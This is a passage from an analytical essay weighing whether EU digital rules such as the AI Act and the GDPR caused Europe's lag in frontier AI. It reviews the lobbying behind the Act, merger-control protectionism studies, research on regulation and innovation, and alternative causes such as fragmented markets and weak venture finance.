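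Voss replied that the Parliament could not accept the proposal. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that another meeting on 27 November made no progress. By then the Commission had drafted a compromise. According to Meyer (2023) in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, it would require makers of particularly powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring. He called this "weak sauce" compared with what the Parliament wanted.

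The December deal was a compromise. The three governments had asked for a code with no penalties at first, but the law includes fines. It imposes binding duties on all developers of general-purpose models and stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk. But Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that negotiators deleted most of the Parliament's binding obligations, including checks on fundamental rights. It says only GPT-4, the model then behind OpenAI's best chatbot, exceeded the computing threshold for the stricter duties at the time. Open-source models, which anyone may download and modify, are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The law also lets developers use a Code of Practice to show compliance, which preserves part of the joint paper's approach.

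The most common explanation is that the governments were protecting national champions. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) attributes the open-source exceptions largely to the three governments and describes the exceptions as an attempt to keep national industries competitive. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes President Macron as openly lobbying for exemptions for companies such as Mistral, though it notes that LAION, a German non-profit, campaigned for open source. AI companies had easy access to officials. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Mistral had only 22 employees, but Cédric O, Macron's former digital minister, was a cofounder and its main lobbyist. While in office in 2022, O said "we need more regulation", but a year later he helped organise an open letter from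 150 European companies against the draft Act.

O's reversal fits the theory that having an industry changes people's minds, although he had also changed jobs. France, the home of Mistral, was the firmest opponent of strict rules, according to the German news service Table.Media. Italy fits the theory less well because it signed the joint paper despite having no developer of similar prominence.

The European companies were also too small to explain why France and Germany asked for such a large change. If Europeans owned 5 percent of the industry's profits, a generous estimate for 2023, the regulator in the model would lower its strictness only from 6 to about 5.5. The two governments were probably thinking of the industry they hoped to have, as Wissing's remark suggests, or giving their companies' interests far more weight than those of other residents.

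American companies may also have done much of the persuading. In December 2023, before the outcome was clear, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributed the turnaround to lobbying by large technology companies, whose chief executives had toured European capitals. Three months later the same group wrote that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales". Both accounts can be true if the large companies and the startups wanted the same thing. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. In response, Green members of the Parliament asked whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, though the investment alone doesn't show that it had.

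The Global Governance Institute's *Last minute national objections to the EU's AI Act are a mistake* allowed for a less suspicious reading, that France and Germany might just have been bargaining in the usual way. Their argument that law should regulate uses also had a respectable precedent, since the Commission's original proposal sorted AI by use. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, Aleph Alpha had urged the same distinction in its lobbying papers, so it is hard to tell whether the governments were acting on principle or in the company's interest.

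Mistral's chief executive called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder called it "fine". Germany has continued to prefer light rules. According to the broadcaster DW, a later digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, promised "lean" oversight of AI focused on the economy's needs.

The dispute supports the idea that domestic companies soften a government's position, particularly in France. But it is a single episode, and ChatGPT changed governments' hopes and fears about AI at the same time as it helped European startups, so the two effects are hard to separate. The dispute offers little support for the charge of protectionism, because the governments with companies to protect asked for rules that would have spared OpenAI and Google as well.

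### Protectionism in merger control

Merger control allows a better test of protectionism, because the Commission has decided thousands of comparable cases. Companies planning a large merger that affects the European market must notify the Commission, wherever they are based. The Commission can approve the deal, with or without conditions, or open a longer investigation, which may end in a ban.

Suspicion of the European Commission's motives grew out of a few famous cases. In 1997 the Commission made Boeing give up exclusive supply contracts before it could buy McDonnell Douglas, and American critics said the aim was to protect Airbus, Boeing's European rival. In 2001 the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which the US Department of Justice had approved.

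Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick, in *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, tested whether the European Commission favors European companies, using more than 5,000 mergers reported to it between 1990 and 2014. Earlier studies had covered a few hundred at most. They compared how often the Commission challenged similar deals when the buyers and targets had different nationalities. A protectionist regulator should have challenged foreign purchases of European companies most often. Across dozens of statistical tests, the Commission challenged those deals at the same rate as others or slightly less often.

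A different method gave less favourable results for the Commission's early merger decisions. *Market reactions to European merger regulation* (Aktas, de Bodt and colleagues, 2011) used share prices to estimate whether investors expected each merger to hurt European competitors. Competitors usually benefit from higher prices if a merger creates a monopoly, so if their shares fall, investors probably expect tougher competition, which is good for consumers. An earlier study of 290 mergers from 1990 to 2000, by three of the same researchers, had found that the Commission was more likely to intervene against a foreign buyer when the European competitors' shares fell, as a protectionist regulator would.

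They then added 184 mergers from 2001 to 2007 and found that this pattern had disappeared. The change began around 2002, when a European court overturned three of the Commission's merger bans and criticised its economic reasoning. The Commission later appointed a chief economist for competition and created panels to challenge its staff's arguments.

Both studies can be right, because Bradford and colleagues asked whether foreign buyers fared worse in general, while Aktas and colleagues asked whether they fared worse when a European competitor stood to lose. A regulator could protect a few companies in a few important cases without changing the overall rate much. But the share-price study covers only listed companies and less than a tenth as many mergers as the other study, and its evidence of bias comes entirely from the 1990s. Neither study can include mergers that foreign companies never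 proposed because they expected a refusal. If many foreign buyers held back their riskier deals, the ones they did propose would look unusually easy to approve.

Bradford and her coauthors write in ProMarket that they have not ruled out occasional protectionism and are reluctant to generalise beyond mergers. But they point out that the same Commission department handles other competition cases, so a bias only in those cases would need some explanation. Generalising from mergers to the AI Act is harder to justify. Commission officials decide merger cases under an existing law and may have to defend their reasoning in court, whereas ministers and members of parliament wrote the AI Act and could bargain over it much more freely.

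National governments have been keener than the Commission to favour European companies. In 2019 the Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens of Germany and Alstom of France, although both governments wanted a European champion that could compete with China. Bradford (2023), in *Can EU merger control resist the turn towards protectionism?*, reports that some member states want competition law to serve industrial policy. She advises against this, arguing that neutral enforcement keeps European companies competitive. If those governments prevail, the Commission's record up to 2014 will be a poor guide to how it will treat foreign companies.

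## What studies find when rules change: effects on invention

Studies that isolate the effect of a rule find that some rules reduce invention, but the more reliable estimates are far smaller than Europe's shortfall in AI. To measure such an effect, researchers have to work out what would have happened without the rule. This is difficult because rule changes tend to coincide with economic or political shifts, as Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* points out, and a rule's effects may take years to appear. Researchers usually compare the firms, industries or countries that a rule covers with similar ones that it does not.

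### French firms just below 50 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used this threshold to study how labour rules affect patenting in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*. Companies with 49 and 51 employees are otherwise much alike, so the rules are the most likely cause of any sudden change in behaviour at that size.

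The study matched tax records from 1994 to 2007 with patents for 182,347 firms that began with 10 to 100 employees. The share of firms that patented rose almost steadily with size until just below 50 employees, where it dropped. Above 50 it rose again, but more slowly. This slowdown doesn't appear in Britain or the United States, where labour regulation doesn't increase as sharply at 50 employees.

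A further test covered 20,640 exporting manufacturers. When foreign demand for a firm's products grew for reasons outside its control, the firm usually patented more, with a 10 percent larger market leading to about 1.1 percent more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, apparently because growth would have pushed them over the threshold. This is better evidence than the drop, since firms of different sizes may differ in ways unrelated to regulation.

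To estimate the loss for the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues needed a model. They treated the rules as a tax, τ, on the profits of every firm above the threshold. If the tax discourages innovation, patents should rise less steeply with size above 50 employees than below it. The model predicts the ratio of the two slopes, which they measured as 0.949:

(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)) = 0.949

Here η describes how quickly research becomes more expensive as a firm tries to innovate more. A value of 1.5, taken from earlier research, makes the exponent 2 and τ about 2.6 percent. A small tax on profits therefore cuts innovation by about twice the tax rate, or about 5 percent in a firm above the threshold. Including the firms that stay just below 50 employees and the new firms that never start, the total loss of innovation is 5.7 percent. Without the rules, France's economy would grow by about 1.7 percent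 a year instead of 1.6 percent. The welfare loss is equivalent to at least 2.2 percent of consumption.

These totals are much less certain than the drop below the threshold. When the researchers allowed for statistical error in the two slopes, the middle half of their simulations gave losses from 1.0 to 10.5 percent. Setting η at 2, as some earlier work does, lowers the estimated loss to 2.9 percent. The sample also leaves out the largest French companies, which own many of the country's patents.

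Only incremental innovation fell. The drop in patenting among firms with just under 50 employees was barely visible for the 10 percent of patents that later inventors cited most and for patents with unusually novel text. A minor improvement that takes a firm from 49 to 51 employees brings all the extra duties for little gain, but a breakthrough that doubles the firm's size is worth having despite them.

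Other labour rules may hinder breakthroughs. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Griffith and Macartney, who compared subsidiaries of multinational companies in countries with different levels of job protection. They found the reverse, that strict protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. One possible reason is that a company has more to lose from a risky project if it can't easily dismiss staff.

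### Apps after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It lets people see, correct and erase the data that companies hold about them, and limits how companies may use it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is higher.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps each quarter then fell by 47.2 percent. Janßen and colleagues attribute both changes to the law, reasoning that it raised developers' costs and reduced their income from targeted advertising, which made apps with few users unprofitable.

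Developers can't predict which of their apps will succeed, so when fewer apps enter the market, future hits are lost along with the failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimate that users will eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps, not counting the value of better privacy.

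The study has no comparison group, because the GDPR covers any app with users in the EU, wherever its developer is based. Researchers at the University of Oxford replied that Google was the more likely cause of the exits. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it then removed those that developers had not updated. It also removed apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. This was the store's first large clean-up in ten years. The number of apps began to fall in late March 2018, when nearly 117,000 disappeared in a single day. The GDPR did not apply until almost two months later.

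Apple's store had no comparable drop, going from 2.03 million apps in the second quarter of 2018 to 1.96 million in the third. The Oxford researchers add that Europe accounted for less than 18 percent of Google Play's revenue, which makes it surprising that a European law would drive out a third of all apps.

The comparison with Apple is not decisive, because Apple charges developers $99 a year and had always removed outdated apps, so it probably had fewer neglected apps that a new law could push out. Even so, Google's clean-up makes the estimate of exits unreliable. The clean-up explains the fall in new apps less well, although Google was also reviewing submissions more strictly by then.

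The GDPR probably drove out some apps. In October 2019 Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey did not include developers who had quit altogether, so it may understate the effect.

### American venture capital in Europe

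Research on venture capital has better comparison groups. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, summarizes work by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin, Mario Leccese and Liad Wagman. They examined 97,717 deals in the United States and 24 EU countries between 2014 and 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13 percent. The researchers found no statistically significant fall in deals by European investors.

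A gap that opened between Europe and America in 2018 could have had many causes. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a newer version of the study, therefore adds another comparison. It measures how funding changed in Europe's data-heavy industries relative to its other industries, then subtracts the same difference for the United States. This removes the effect of any shock that hit all European startups equally or hit data-heavy industries everywhere. In the European industries most exposed to the law, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2 percent.

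Some American investors seem to have changed how they invested in Europe instead of leaving. According to NBER, the share of European deals with both American and EU investors rose by 37 percentage points, mostly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led. The fall in American-led deals also eased over time. Startups raising money for the first time lost the most, which is a concern if unexpected inventions come from new companies. But the study measures funding, so it cannot show how many inventions the missing money would have produced. Jia and Wagman disclosed financial support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a policy institute.

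The loss was also small compared with Europe's shortage of venture capital. The researchers estimate that American investment in the EU fell by about $1.6 billion a year. American venture funds have raised around $800 billion more than European ones since 2013, or roughly $65 billion a year, so the loss is between 2 and 3 percent of that difference.

Smaller companies seem to have borne more of the GDPR's cost. As evidence, Brookings cites a 61-country paper in which companies heavily exposed to EU markets lost an average of 8 percent of their profits and 2 percent of their sales. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), a review for the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that many academics blame the law's harm to innovation on the advantage it gave the largest digital companies, which could afford to comply. The review also cites research by Knut Blind and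 colleagues suggesting that the GDPR reduced radical innovation and moved resources towards incremental work, the opposite of what happened under the French labour rules.

### The Porter hypothesis

Some rules may increase invention. In 1991 Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard, argued that strict environmental rules can push companies to innovate. For example, a company that has to cut its emissions may look for a new process for the first time and find one that uses less energy.

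Meyers and de Streel distinguish three versions of the Porter hypothesis. In the narrow version, rules only steer innovation in a particular direction. In the weak version, they bring about some innovations that would not otherwise have happened. In the strong version, companies become more productive overall because the gains exceed the cost of complying. They find reasonable support for the narrow and weak versions, mainly from environmental policy. Some analyses that pool many studies support the strong version, but other reviewers consider the results inconclusive.

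The narrow and weak versions can both be true even if rules reduce invention overall, as critics claim. A carbon price can lead to more patents for electric motors and fewer for combustion engines, and total patents may still fall if companies spend part of their research budgets on compliance.

Few researchers have tested the hypothesis on digital rules. Soares (2026) did so for the EU's law on crypto-assets, comparing European cryptocurrency startups with firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. The law raised venture funding for the European startups by 7 to 9 percent. All of the increase was in late-stage investment, and early-stage funding did not change significantly. Investors may have valued legal certainty in an industry with a history of fraud. However, Hong Kong began licensing crypto exchanges in 2023, so some of the comparison firms faced new rules too.

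In a broader study, Tomić and Dragičević compared applications to the European Patent Office before and after three EU initiatives: the GDPR, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme, announced in 2019) and the AI Act, which they date from the Commission's 2021 proposal. The table gives the growth in patent applications for each field.

| Field and periods compared | EU | United States | Rest of the world | EU, filtered for quality | United States, filtered for quality |
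|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology, 2015–17 to 2019–22 | 22.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| Green technology, 2016–18 to 2019–21 | 20.2% | 3.2% | 24.7% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| Core AI, 2016–20 to 2021 | 97.9% | 78.6% | 102.3% | 126.7% | 104.9% |

EU patenting grew in all three fields, which rules out only the extreme version of the critics' claim, that rules stop growth altogether. Rules could still have slowed it. Tomić and Dragičević emphasise that patenting grew faster in the EU than in the United States in green technology and AI. But EU patenting grew more slowly than patenting in the rest of the world in all three fields.

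In privacy technology, the EU overtakes the United States only under a quality filter that keeps patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries. This filter may favor Europe, because it would count a team from France, Germany and Belgium but not one from California, Texas and New York. Europe's figure would therefore rise if its countries did more research together.

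Privacy patents are also a poor measure of any harm the GDPR might have caused. These patents cover computer security and cryptography, which a privacy law makes more valuable. The law mainly burdens companies that use personal data, such as app developers, and their losses would not show up in these patents.

Tomić and Dragičević also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of the United States and Japan whose share of privacy patents had closely tracked the EU's before 2018. Afterwards, the EU's share fell 4.6 percentage points behind the mix's. When they ran the same test on eleven other countries, as if each had adopted the GDPR, the EU's result ranked third out of twelve, so it could easily be due to chance.

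They also estimate that regulation explains 1.7 percent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States, with an uncertainty range of −4 to 9.7 percent. They measure regulation with an OECD index of product-market rules, such as barriers to entering a profession. The index does not measure how strict privacy or AI laws are, so this estimate is weak evidence about technology rules.

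### Which features of a rule matter

Meyers and de Streel argue that regulation's effect on innovation depends on what a rule targets and how lawmakers design it. They reject both general deregulation and the idea that regulation naturally drives innovation. Their conclusions are best read as informed judgement, because the review relies on other people's studies and on examples they selected, and because Amazon, Microsoft and several national regulators supported the project.

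In their view, a rule is most likely to help when it corrects a failure that the market would not fix. Their main example from technology is the EU's decision to require a single mobile phone standard, GSM, which gave Nokia and Ericsson a large market in the 1990s while American networks still used competing, incompatible standards. Companies also need a realistic alternative to what they do now. Carbon pricing encouraged innovation because companies could switch to renewable energy or electric equipment. Without such options, it would have worked mostly as a tax.

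Research on environmental rules also often finds that innovation tends to be highest when rules are moderately strict. Very weak rules impose paperwork without giving companies much reason to change, while very strict ones make some companies leave the market. Regulators can look for the right level by adjusting a carbon price, because they can measure emissions. They have no similar measure of fairness or privacy, so they are more likely to misjudge how strict a digital rule should be.

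Meyers and de Streel also favour rules that state a goal and let companies choose how to reach it. The Code of Practice is flexible in principle, because developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. But the Commission has said that developers who don't sign the Code can expect more requests for information, which pressures them to use its methods.

Companies also need time to adapt. They may move engineers from research to compliance if a deadline is too short, or spend the time lobbying against the rule if it is too long. Meyers and de Streel worry that the EU set a bad precedent by delaying parts of the AI Act because technical standards were not ready. Industry helps write those standards and could now work slowly on future ones to win another delay.

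### Early evidence on the AI Act

Most research on the AI Act measures reactions to the Commission's proposal of April 2021, because the law's duties are too recent to study. The AI patents that Tomić and Dragičević count as coming after the Act are all from 2021, and many of the inventors would have finished their research before the proposal appeared. EU spending on chips and digital research also rose so closely in step with regulation that Tomić and Dragičević could not separate the two effects. Their result shows that AI patenting did not collapse as soon as the Commission proposed a law, but not how complying with that law affects invention.

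Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, studied healthcare devices that use AI. They found no sustained, statistically significant change in regulatory approvals or new patents over a six-year period around the Act's announcement, although one of their sources, from the OECD, showed a difference in averages between EU and non-EU countries. Makers of medical devices were already used to strict EU rules, so the prospect of another law may have worried them less than it worried other software companies.

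Neither study covers startup founding, where an effect might appear sooner. An inventor halfway through a project will probably finish it, but someone choosing where to start a company can react to a proposal immediately.

Investment totals are weak evidence of the Act's effect. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), AI's share of European venture capital has risen to 27 percent. Investors are still funding European AI, but AI took nearly half of venture capital worldwide in the first half of 2025, and its share in Europe might have risen further without the Act.

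A few enormous deals also distort the figures. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that they make up about 73 percent of the value of AI investment worldwide. In 2025, IT infrastructure appeared to take 65 percent of Europe's AI venture capital, but most of that came from one investor country's deals in one place. Among the 27 EU members, the share was 28 percent. If a single entry can change the figures this much, a modest effect of regulation would be very hard to detect.

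### Surveys and cost forecasts

Companies' own accounts are more negative than these measurements. Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) asked startups and venture capital firms how the proposed law would affect innovation, competitiveness and costs. The French news site ActuIA reports that the survey covered 113 startups and that the organisers found the comments alarming. However, the respondents were predicting the effects of a draft that negotiators later changed substantially, and they had an interest in getting it softened.

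Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of developers at small European technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, mostly because of checks on data handling and safety. Another 60 percent had made no such changes. Removing a feature hurts customers, but it isn't the same as failing to invent something, since a company might drop a feature it had licensed from an American supplier.

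In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000. The same year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The second figure covers the whole economy rather than one system, and it depends heavily on how many systems count as high-risk. Both forecasts used the Commission's first draft, which contained no duties for general-purpose models, so neither covers what a frontier developer would have to pay.

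### Applying the evidence to frontier AI

These studies use methods that need large numbers of firms or products, and frontier AI has very few. Aghion and colleagues could detect a drop in patenting because they had records for more than 180,000 firms. The EU released one notable model in 2025. A second would have doubled that total, but researchers could not have used a statistical test to determine whether looser rules were the cause.

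The AI Act has a threshold like the French one. A developer could keep training just below 10^25 operations to avoid the stricter duties, as some French firms seem to stop at 49 employees. But too few developers train models near the threshold for the data to show whether this happens.

Large training costs also make some of the evidence from small companies misleading. If documenting and testing a model cost €10 million, an invented figure, that would double the cost of a €10 million training run but add only 1 percent to a €1 billion one. A fixed cost like this could drive out a small developer but would hardly affect a large one, so the results for apps probably exaggerate how much paperwork deters frontier developers. This reasoning does not apply to rules that restrict training data or delay a release, because the losses they cause can grow with the size of the investment.

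But frontier developers usually start small. Meyers and de Streel point out that ChatGPT came from OpenAI, which few people had considered a global technology leader. If success in AI is as hard to predict as Janßen and colleagues found it to be for apps, a modest fall in the number of startups could deprive Europe of a future frontier company, and researchers would have no way to identify which company was lost.

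Comparing European developers with foreign ones would also miss any harm the Act does to both groups. The Act may hurt European companies more because they tend to sell a larger share of their products at home. But if it slowed every frontier developer equally, the comparison would show no effect.

The AI Act cannot have created the American lead in AI, though it could make it harder for Europe to catch up. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020, the year before the Commission proposed the Act. Duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, when American companies were already far ahead. The GDPR came early enough to have contributed, but its measured effect on venture funding is too small to explain much of the gap.

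## Other causes of Europe's technology gap

Bradford's *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) makes the fullest case that most of Europe's technology gap has causes other than digital rules. She argues that Europe fell behind before it had strict digital rules, and that four other differences from the United States explain the gap better: a fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws combined with a fear of failure, and less appeal to foreign talent.

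### When the gap opened

Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. The EU's main digital laws then were a 1995 directive on data protection, which was weaker than the GDPR, and a 2000 directive on online commerce, which protected websites much as American law did. Bradford dates heavier regulation from 2010, when the European Commission opened its first antitrust investigation into Google. Europeans had more than a decade of fairly light rules before then but did not build a company like Google.

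European law was less strict then than it is now, but it was stricter than American law. Legal scholars Anupam Chander and Tal Zarsky, whom Bradford sets out to answer, think the difference mattered. Chander wrote that strict privacy rules "hobbled internet startups" in Europe. Zarsky suggested that Facebook, Gmail and Amazon might not exist if the whole world had strictly followed the 1995 directive. These arguments describe how privacy law could have held companies back, but they don't measure how much it did.

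Evidence from earlier decades supports Bradford's timing better than the examples of Google and Facebook do. *Income, sovereignty, and cohesion* (Herbertson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces Europe's lag to the computing revolution that began in the 1970s. It cites research showing that European productivity, after allowing for labour and capital, was flat from the early 1990s, while American productivity accelerated because of chips, software and computers. The EU had almost no digital rules when that divergence began.

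The timing argument is weaker for AI, because large language models appeared after the GDPR. In a 2025 review of Bradford's article for Jotwell, Zarsky wrote that EU limits on the use of data would probably have a significant effect on AI development in Europe. But American AI developers drew on money, computing power and staff from companies that had grown large well before 2018, so some of their advantage predates the law too.

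Bradford also doubts that EU rules are severe enough to have done much damage. They are compromises among 27 governments, and most aim to ease trade within the EU as well as to protect people. They have mainly targeted large American companies, which have kept innovating. But those companies were already rich when the strictest rules began to apply to them, and Bradford accepts that compliance is harder for small firms. The large companies' continued innovation is therefore poor evidence of how the same rules affect European startups.

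### Four differences from the United States

A company that wants to sell across the EU faces 24 official languages and national differences in tax, consumer law and media law. Amazon, by contrast, began by selling English-language books in the United States, where most people read English. According to Bradford, cross-border sales made up only 4 percent of the digital services consumed in the EU in 2015. Common rules have not always helped, because governments apply them differently or late. The Commission took eleven member states to court for failing to write a 2019 copyright directive fully into national law.

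EPICENTER's *Draghi's Dilemma* (2025) puts trade barriers between EU member states at the equivalent of a 45 percent tariff on goods and 110 percent on services. Economists usually infer such figures from how little countries trade with one another, so the estimates can reflect language and habit as well as law.

Bradford defends the EU's digital laws as a way to avoid fragmentation. Without the GDPR or the AI Act, she argues, companies would face 27 different national laws rather than no regulation. The argument is persuasive for privacy, which many member states already regulated. It is more speculative for AI, since some governments might have chosen not to regulate it, and Italy has added its own law despite the AI Act.

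European startups have relied more on banks than American ones have. If a bank lends to ten risky startups and only one succeeds, the interest from that one can't cover the losses on the other nine. A venture capital fund owns shares, so one enormous success can pay for many failures. American venture funds grew quickly after reforms in the late 1970s let pension funds buy riskier assets. By some estimates, the money entrusted to venture funds rose tenfold in the early 1980s. Many European pension funds still face restrictions on such investments. European companies can often raise their first money at home, but Europe's venture capital, as a share of America's, is about half as large in late funding rounds as in early ones.

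Herbertson and colleagues report that European venture investment averaged 0.3 percent of GDP over the decade to 2024, less than a third of the American level, but they think the problem is "mainly one of demand". If Europe had more companies capable of leading a new industry, they argue, both European and American investors would fund them. Some of Bradford's own evidence fits this view, since American venture firms tripled their investment in European companies between 2020 and 2021, to $83 billion. So the shortage of capital may be partly a result of Europe's technology gap as well as a cause of it.

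Of Bradford's four causes, bankruptcy law has the weakest support. Founders often start with their own savings and credit, and can be left with personal debts if the business fails. The legal scholar John Armour compared the United States with ten European jurisdictions and found that harsher personal insolvency laws discourage people from starting risky companies. But the OECD found that failure cost entrepreneurs least in the United States, Canada and Turkey, and that Sweden was among the countries where it cost most. Sweden nevertheless patents more per person than the United States, and Turkey is not a technology leader. Bradford also cites a study that found no relationship between a Finnish bankruptcy reform and entrepreneurship.

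She adds that Europeans attach more stigma to failure. In one analysis, 39 percent of American press coverage of entrepreneurship was positive, compared with 17 percent in Germany. Culture and law are hard to separate, because people have good reason to fear failure where the law punishes it.

The evidence on talent is more directly about AI. Of the startups on *Forbes* magazine's 2019 list of promising North American AI companies, 66 percent had at least one first-generation immigrant founder, and most of those founders had come to study. Another survey found that 60 percent of the world's top AI researchers worked at American institutions and 11 percent at European ones. Europe has no comparable data on immigrant founders, so Bradford uses patent data instead. Between 1991 and 2010, foreign nationals made up 7 percent of inventors living in the United States and less than 2.5 percent of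 those in twelve European countries.

In more recent patent data, however, Tomić and Dragičević find a net flow of AI talent from the United States to the EU. But patent records omit founders and researchers who don't file patents, so this finding doesn't show that Europe is winning the competition for the people who build frontier models.

Bradford admits that it is hard to measure how much each cause contributes. This is a serious limitation, because she criticises others for attributing the gap between two economies to a single difference, yet much of her own case rests on similar comparisons. The pension reforms are better evidence than most, since venture funding surged soon after the law changed.

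### Where Draghi agrees and disagrees

Draghi's 2024 report, which lists closing the innovation gap first among its three areas for action, also attributes the gap to fragmented markets and weak finance. It criticizes European research as well. By one measure of publications in leading journals, the EU has three of the world's top 50 research institutions, compared with 21 in the United States and 15 in China.

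Unlike Bradford, Draghi includes digital regulation among the causes. In a passage that Patrick Collison reproduces in *Draghi on Europe*, he calls regulatory barriers "particularly onerous in the tech sector, especially for young companies". Collison and his brother grew up in Ireland but left to study in the United States and founded the payments company Stripe in San Francisco.

According to the report, rules do harm in two ways. Costly procedures that vary from country to country discourage inventors from registering their inventions, which is a form of the fragmentation Bradford describes. EU laws also regulate how companies behave before any harm has occurred, a criticism that applies to the digital rules she defends. According to ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024), Draghi criticized the GDPR and the AI Act most sharply, warning that with such laws "we are killing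 our companies". His counts of laws and regulators do not show how much invention those laws prevented, so they give little reason to prefer his ranking of the causes to Bradford's.

The problems the two agree on have been slow to change. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, calculates that the EU has implemented 30 percent of Draghi's recommendations, and lists removing the barriers between national capital markets among the hardest tasks left. Governments worried about dependence on America also now want European alternatives to American technology services, and CERRE's *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026) warns that paying for these could divert money from new inventions.

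### Middle technologies and the cost of failure

Herbertson and colleagues think counting invention as a single activity hides Europe's main weakness. They distinguish "first mover" innovation, which creates new technologies and industries, from incremental innovation, which improves existing ones. In 2003, Europe's leading companies spent about as much on research as leading American companies. Two decades later, the leading American technology companies were spending several times more, while Europe's largest research budgets were still mostly in older industries such as cars and medicines.

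Dietrich and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that Herbertson and colleagues cite, call this a "middle-technology trap". Established companies spend most of their research money on improving what they already sell. They also compete with newer companies for engineers and capital, so fewer new companies become large, and the next decade's research budgets go to the same industries. If this is right, higher spending alone won't help much, because most of it will go to those industries too. The EU's programmes may reinforce this pattern. Its Horizon research grants tend to favour lower-risk collaborations, while its regional funds spread money widely, even though frontier companies cluster in a few large cities.

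Herbertson and colleagues treat medicines as an old industry, but BioNTech's vaccine shows that an old industry can produce a new technology. They also find that the United States has pulled ahead in incremental patents since 2000 while Europe's output has stagnated, so Europe's trouble can't be only that it specialises in small improvements.

The cost of dismissing staff is one reason why a company might avoid risky projects. Suppose that a project costs I, pays V with probability p and, if it fails, costs a further F to wind down, including severance pay. Its expected profit is

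pV − I − (1 − p)F

The table compares a risky project with a safe one, using invented figures.

| Project | Chance of success (p) | Payoff (V) | Cost (I) | Expected profit if F = 10 | Expected profit if F = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1/5 | 700 | 100 | 32 | −24 |
| Safe | 9/10 | 130 | 100 | 16 | 9 |

The company chooses the risky project if failure is cheap, but if failure is expensive, that project loses money on average and only the safe one is worth doing. A difference in failure costs as large as that between 10 and 80 is plausible. Herbertson and colleagues cite an estimate by Yann Coatanlem and Oliver Coste that restructuring can cost six to ten times as much in Europe as in the United States.

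Countries can make failure cheaper for companies without removing all protection for workers. Bozkaya and Kerr found stronger venture capital markets in countries that protect workers mainly through unemployment benefits than in those that restrict dismissals. Denmark combines easy dismissal with generous benefits and retraining, a system known as "flexicurity". But Denmark has not produced a frontier AI developer, so flexible labour law is not enough on its own. The argument about dismissal costs also fits large companies better than AI startups, which have few employees and spend heavily on computing. Bradford notes that American technology companies moved into generative AI by dropping other projects and laying off thousands of workers, which would have been harder in much of Europe.

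Herbertson and colleagues argue that all these weaknesses reinforce one another, so fixing one at a time will fail. For example, startups struggle to grow partly because they lack investment, and their slow growth keeps investors away. They illustrate a way out with a model of two countries. At first, there is so little innovation that private companies have no incentive to invest. Both governments then commit to public investment and reform, which makes private investment worthwhile. Each country's companies also benefit from discoveries in the other, so more investment in one leads to more in the other, until both settle at a higher level.

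To put this into practice, they propose that a group of willing countries, including Britain, borrow about €1 trillion a year. They assume in their model that companies will respond strongly once governments act, so the model shows how the plan could succeed but provides little evidence that it would.

### Countries with lighter AI rules

Britain, Japan, Canada and Switzerland are similar to EU countries and have lighter AI rules, but none has a leading frontier developer of its own, which suggests that the EU's rules are not the main obstacle. The nearest exception is Google DeepMind in Britain, but its owner is American. Britain has left AI mostly to existing regulators, and Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that promotes the technology and sets no fines. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, and Switzerland decided the following month to adapt its existing laws instead of writing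 a general one.

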